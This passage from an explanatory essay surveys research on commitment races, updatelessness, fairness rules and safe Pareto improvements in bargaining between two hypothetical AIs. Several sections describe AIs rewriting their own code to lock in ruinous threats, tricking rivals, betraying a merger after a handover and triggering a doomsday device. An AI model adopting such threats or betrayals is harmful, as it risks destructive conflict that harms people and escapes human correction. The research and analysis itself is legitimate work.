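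*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, also treats a decision to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment. In its example, two AIs, A and B, can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has. They could promise to back down in that case, but each might fear that the other would exploit the promise. If A would drop its demand whenever B had bound itself to demand 51%, B would have an incentive to bind itself to that demand.

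Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee the disaster and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early may make them choose before they have thought enough. An AI could also make itself keep a ruinous threat by changing its code. People can't do this just by deciding to, so the fact that they rarely carry out such threats doesn't show that AIs would rarely do so. Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify more work on commitment races, though he is not certain they will be a serious problem.

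### Learning and holding firm

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) presents commitment races as one case of a general trade-off. If A plans to see what B demands and then respond as well as it can, A will never fight a war it could have avoided by giving way. But if B learns of this plan, it will insist on 51, and A will accept 49. If A instead ignores B's demands, B can't exploit it this way, but A will end up fighting any B that has already bound itself.

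Soto argues that A can't avoid the choice between flexibility and firmness by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depended on what A had learned, B could exploit it too. If it didn't, A would just be updateless about those facts. A therefore has to make the choice using its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it takes in new information.

Different priors lead to different choices. In the game of Chicken above, A should accommodate if it starts out 95% sure that B will insist, but should insist if it starts out 50% sure. Two updateless AIs can therefore adopt clashing policies without either making a mistake that the other could point out.

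Soto applies the argument to calculation as well as observation. In counterfactual mugging, Omega could use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and an agent that calculated the digit too soon might lose the benefit of a policy covering both possibilities. A reader suggested that agents should update on everything they calculate and stay updateless only about what they observe, so that they never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and expected that some agents would still try to exploit those that separated them. The reader thought the benefit was worth some losses.

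It is also unclear whether competition would favour very updateless agents or ones that always adapt to others. Soto compares a very updateless agent to a gambler who stakes too much on each bet. Such an agent gains a lot when its prior is right, but one costly conflict could ruin it. An agent that always adapts avoids such conflicts but may gradually lose its resources to bullies.

### When two fair rules clash

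Two AIs can clash even if neither is greedy, since two well-known rules for dividing gains sometimes give different splits. In the original example, both rules give A 58 and B 42 because the AIs can exchange resources one for one and would each gain at most 20 over war.

Suppose both AIs get nothing if negotiation fails, and B can use at most 50 of the 100 units. With A's payoff listed first, the boundary of possible payoffs runs from (0, 50) to (50, 50) to (100, 0).

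- The Nash solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains. If A gets x and B gets 100 − x, the largest product available is at x = 50, where it is 2,500. The result is (50, 50).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. A could hope for 100 and B for 50, and both can have two-thirds of that. The result is about (67, 33).

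Each rule follows from a short list of reasonable-sounding principles, and the lists differ in one item. Nash required that the result stay the same when deals nobody would have chosen are removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that a side not end up worse off because its opportunities have improved.

If A has bound itself to accept no less than 67 units, and B no less than 50, they need 117 but have only 100 to divide, so both get nothing. Kokotajlo describes two well-meaning AIs that end up with incompatible commitments like these. After thinking briefly about game theory, each changes its code to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into war.

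Such a dispute could arise even in the original example. A might think each side's share should match its odds of winning a war, which would give A 60. B might think they should split the saving equally, which would give B 42. These claims exceed the total by 2 units, and if neither side will accept less, they fight a war that destroys 20.

### Does agreement get easier as agents get smarter?

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's picture of updateless agents that are afraid to learn. He replied that an updateless agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so learning doesn't make it abandon a policy that was worth having. In his view, it would need to stay ignorant only if another agent punished it specifically for knowing something, and that agent ought to end up worse off for doing so.

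Soto agreed with this account and said that describing updateless agents as "scared" of information had been a caricature. An updateless A can learn anything about B, but must still decide, from its prior, whether to let its actions depend on what it learns. Doing so can help A avoid a needless war but makes it easier to exploit. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent can learn safely, but not that two such agents will choose compatible policies. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on beliefs, or on ideas of fairness, that let them coordinate.

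They also disagree about how much intelligence would help. As Soto understands Yudkowsky's view, superintelligences would surely be clever enough to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. Soto accepts that superintelligences will probably solve many problems that look impossible to people, but thinks this holds mainly for problems of fixed difficulty. As a Go player improves, it becomes easier for it to beat a human but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves just as much. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing a copy. As A and B become more capable, they get better at coordinating, but also at tricking each other into accepting a smaller share. Coordination might improve faster than trickery, but Soto thinks that extra assumption needs its own argument.

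The comparison with Go is a little too pessimistic. In Go, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no discovery can help both. A and B can save 20 units by agreeing, so both would welcome a reliable method for doing so. Greater intelligence should make such methods easier to find, but A and B might still fail to adopt one in time, or to agree on which one to adopt. Soto thinks it less likely than not that superintelligences will generally coordinate as easily as Yudkowsky expects.

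### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

An AI that commits early may have failed to imagine something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) gives the example of an AI that has never conceived of certain attitudes to fairness that a rival might hold. The AI's prior leaves these attitudes out entirely, rather than assigning them a low probability.

A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its original policy after discovering a possibility it had not previously conceived of. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

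Suppose A bound itself to 67 in the fairness example without imagining that B might have bound itself to the Nash solution, and then meets a B that insists on 50. Let s be the share of AIs like B that would insist on 50 whatever A did, and suppose the rest would accept 33 if they predicted that A would never yield. A policy of never yielding is worth 67(1 − s) to A on average. A policy of yielding is worth 50, because even a flexible B would insist on 50 if it predicted that A would yield. An open-minded A yields if it concludes that it should have originally estimated s at above 25%.

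This exposes A to exploitation. A flexible B could insist on 50 just to make A think of the rigid kind of B. If A then decides that s was above 25%, it backs down, and B gets 50 instead of 33. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that in general no policy can both be best by the agent's improved prior and protect it from this kind of manipulation. One version of the proposal keeps the old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. The post favors the version that accepts some exploitation, because the first version can lead an agent to follow a policy it now considers a mistake.

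The proposal helps an AI recover from a commitment it made too early, but it doesn't specify which prior the AI should have had. The post mentions treating all possibilities as equally likely and favouring simple hypotheses, without settling on either. Two open-minded AIs could still revise their priors differently and end up at war.

### Making a clash less harmful

A and B might give up on agreeing about the division and agree only to make disagreement less destructive. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why binding joint agreements aren't enough to settle a game like Chicken. If both drivers expect the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who goes straight. Similarly, if A expects 67 and B expects 51, neither will accept 58–42, even if they could enforce it perfectly.

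A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it by sending an army. If both do, the war is worth −3 to each country. The improvement works as follows:

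1. Both countries tell their representatives to send only an unarmed leader, whether or not they demand the desert.
2. They also tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were as bad as war, at −3.
3. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should play it in the same way and make demands just as often.
4. If both demand the desert, the countries get 1 each instead of −3.

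Neither country has to predict what the representatives will do. But the instructions must be binding, visible, and conditional on the other country giving the same ones. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed rival.

A and B could replace their war with a simulated one. If their demands clash, their successor holds a lottery that gives everything to A's goal with 60% probability and to B's goal otherwise. A clash is then worth 60 to A and 40 to B, instead of the 48 and 32 they would get from a real war.

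But making a clash harmless encourages larger demands. With the lottery in place, A gets 60 by insisting against a B that insists, but only 49 by giving way. Each does better by insisting, whatever the other does, so they always end up with the lottery. B then expects 40, more than from war but less than the 42 it would get from an ordinary agreement. If the only alternatives were war and a 58–42 deal, B would reject the lottery whenever it thought the deal was more than 80% likely.

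DiGiovanni therefore wants agents to bargain as if conflict were still as harmful as before. One condition is that an AI's demands must be the same as they would have been if the other side had refused to take part. But to check this, A would have to verify what B would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than verifying what B will do. DiGiovanni lists this as an open problem and suggests that an AI might get around it by giving its successor a substitute goal for rivals to threaten instead of its real one. A rival could then check that the goal had changed without working out what the AI would otherwise have done.

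Sauerberg and Oesterheld preserve the incentives differently. The players settle the dispute in a symbolic game and commit to real actions and payments based on the result. Every payoff must be a rescaled version of the original, so that the players have no reason to play differently. Under their conditions, payments between A and B can't improve the Chicken game above. Every outcome except war already uses all 100 units, so those payoffs can't change without hurting someone. Any rescaling that keeps those payoffs fixed also keeps the war payoffs at 48 and 32, even if A and B fight only in the symbolic game and the 20 units that a real war would destroy survive.

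A and B can't keep those 20 units without encouraging each other to insist, but they can sell them in advance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling an outsider a claim that pays out if the symbolic game ends badly. Suppose A and B each insist 90% of the time, a rate at which neither gains by changing. They clash 81% of the time, so the claim is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 units. If they split the price equally, A's average rises from 49.9 to 58 and B's from 33.9 to 42, the same as under the original merger. This requires an outsider who can pay and has no influence over the game.

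Players may also disagree about which improvement to choose. In the original example, A might want a lottery at 60–40 odds while B insists on a fair coin, which would bring back the bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments made improvements available far more often, but generally made it harder for the players to choose between those improvements.

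DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, get around part of this problem with renegotiation programs. Such a program makes its usual demand and, if that leads to conflict with another renegotiation program, proposes less harmful alternatives. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, explain the resulting guarantee. Each agent gets at least as much as in its least preferred efficient deal, meaning a deal that nobody could improve without hurting someone. They also show that each agent has its own reason to use such a program, provided that:

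- the agents commit independently of each other;
- everyone can verify every commitment; and
- no agent expects the others to bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate.

The guarantee can be weak. In the fairness example, the efficient deals range from (50, 50) to (100, 0). The least A can get is 50 and the least B can get is nothing, so the guaranteed result is (50, 0). This protects A from a total loss but doesn't help B. In the original example, the guarantee helps neither, because both would rather fight than accept the efficient division that is worst for them. The method is most valuable when conflict would be worse than surrender, as in a nuclear war.

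DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that earlier decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a substitute goal. In April 2026, DiGiovanni also reported that AI models were mostly poor at reasoning about these schemes, even when given a lot of background material.

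### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't have to hurry, because an agent only needs to commit before it reads the other's commitment, or before it has thought so much that others can no longer simulate it. It can therefore avoid looking at the other's commitment, think for as long as it likes, and choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

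The post also makes the penalty for a clash gradual. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The second penalty shrinks both shares until they settle at 47%, so an overlap of 2 points destroys 6% of the pie. The second penalty also discourages an agent from demanding 70% in the hope of meeting a timid partner. Without it, the agent would still get 49% if it met a firm one.

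Larger mistakes do far more damage. Under the same rule, two agents that each demanded 60% would get 20% each, and if each demanded two-thirds, they would get nothing. The scheme works well only if both sides already have similar ideas of a fair share.

A and B could also use chance to make war less likely when their demands conflict. Suppose A insists on 60, and B, which considers 58–42 fair, fights with a probability of one in six instead of always fighting. A then expects 5/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 48 = 58, so it gains nothing by demanding the extra 2 units. A reader of Soto's post suggested a similar policy for Chicken, in which a driver facing someone committed to going straight goes straight often enough to make the other regret the commitment. Soto replied that the other driver might in turn punish a driver whose idea of fairness is too far from its own. Policies like these can deter only agents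 that expect them.

The 2025 post's author soon lost confidence in the argument about time, putting the chance that the solution would work at 75% a day after publishing and reporting a flaw that might be fatal three days after that. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, to yield to any opponent that had bound itself without knowing about the exception. This would spare the agent some wars and could not have encouraged those opponents to bind themselves. But if agents add such exceptions, an opponent that rushes to commit without thinking wins after all. The author still thought that gradual penalties could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

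Another participant argued that refusing an unfair demand can deter the earlier decision to make it, even if the agent making the demand can no longer change its mind. The author thought this might be right, although it requires a simple agent to have predicted that a more complex one would refuse.

Blindfolding would in any case be difficult for A and B, because they are rivals who know each other's strength and have to inspect each other before merging. By the time they negotiate, each will probably have learned a lot about what the other might accept.

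### What perfect enforcement would leave unsolved

Even if every commitment were certain to hold, bargaining problems would remain: commitment races, clashes between fairness rules, and disputes over which safe Pareto improvement to use. Better enforcement could even make a race more dangerous by making it harder for an AI to back down at the last moment. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage, but they rely on binding instructions that both sides can check, so they can't replace enforcement.

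Differences in priors affect both bargaining and enforcement. An updateless B honours the merger only if its prior gives A at least a 71% chance of reading B correctly. If B settled its policy when it thought that chance was 60%, it will attack after the handover, even if A actually reads B with 95% accuracy. A will usually foresee the attack and refuse to hand over, so the likely result is war at the outset, but one time in twenty A will misread B and be betrayed.

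Open-mindedness can also weaken enforcement. After the handover, B might think of a possibility it had never considered, such as that A would have trusted almost anyone, and conclude that attacking had been the best policy all along. A would therefore want B to be open-minded while they negotiate and closed-minded once they have a deal. Joint construction does much of this automatically, because the old B shuts down after the handover and can't reconsider.

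A failed negotiation usually harms A less than a betrayal, because A expects 48 from war but only 24 after a betrayal during the handover. But this assumes that neither side has committed to anything worse than an ordinary war. DiGiovanni imagines one AI that demands half of a successor's values and another that demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both have bound themselves, the device goes off because the commitment was enforceable, and neither gets anything.
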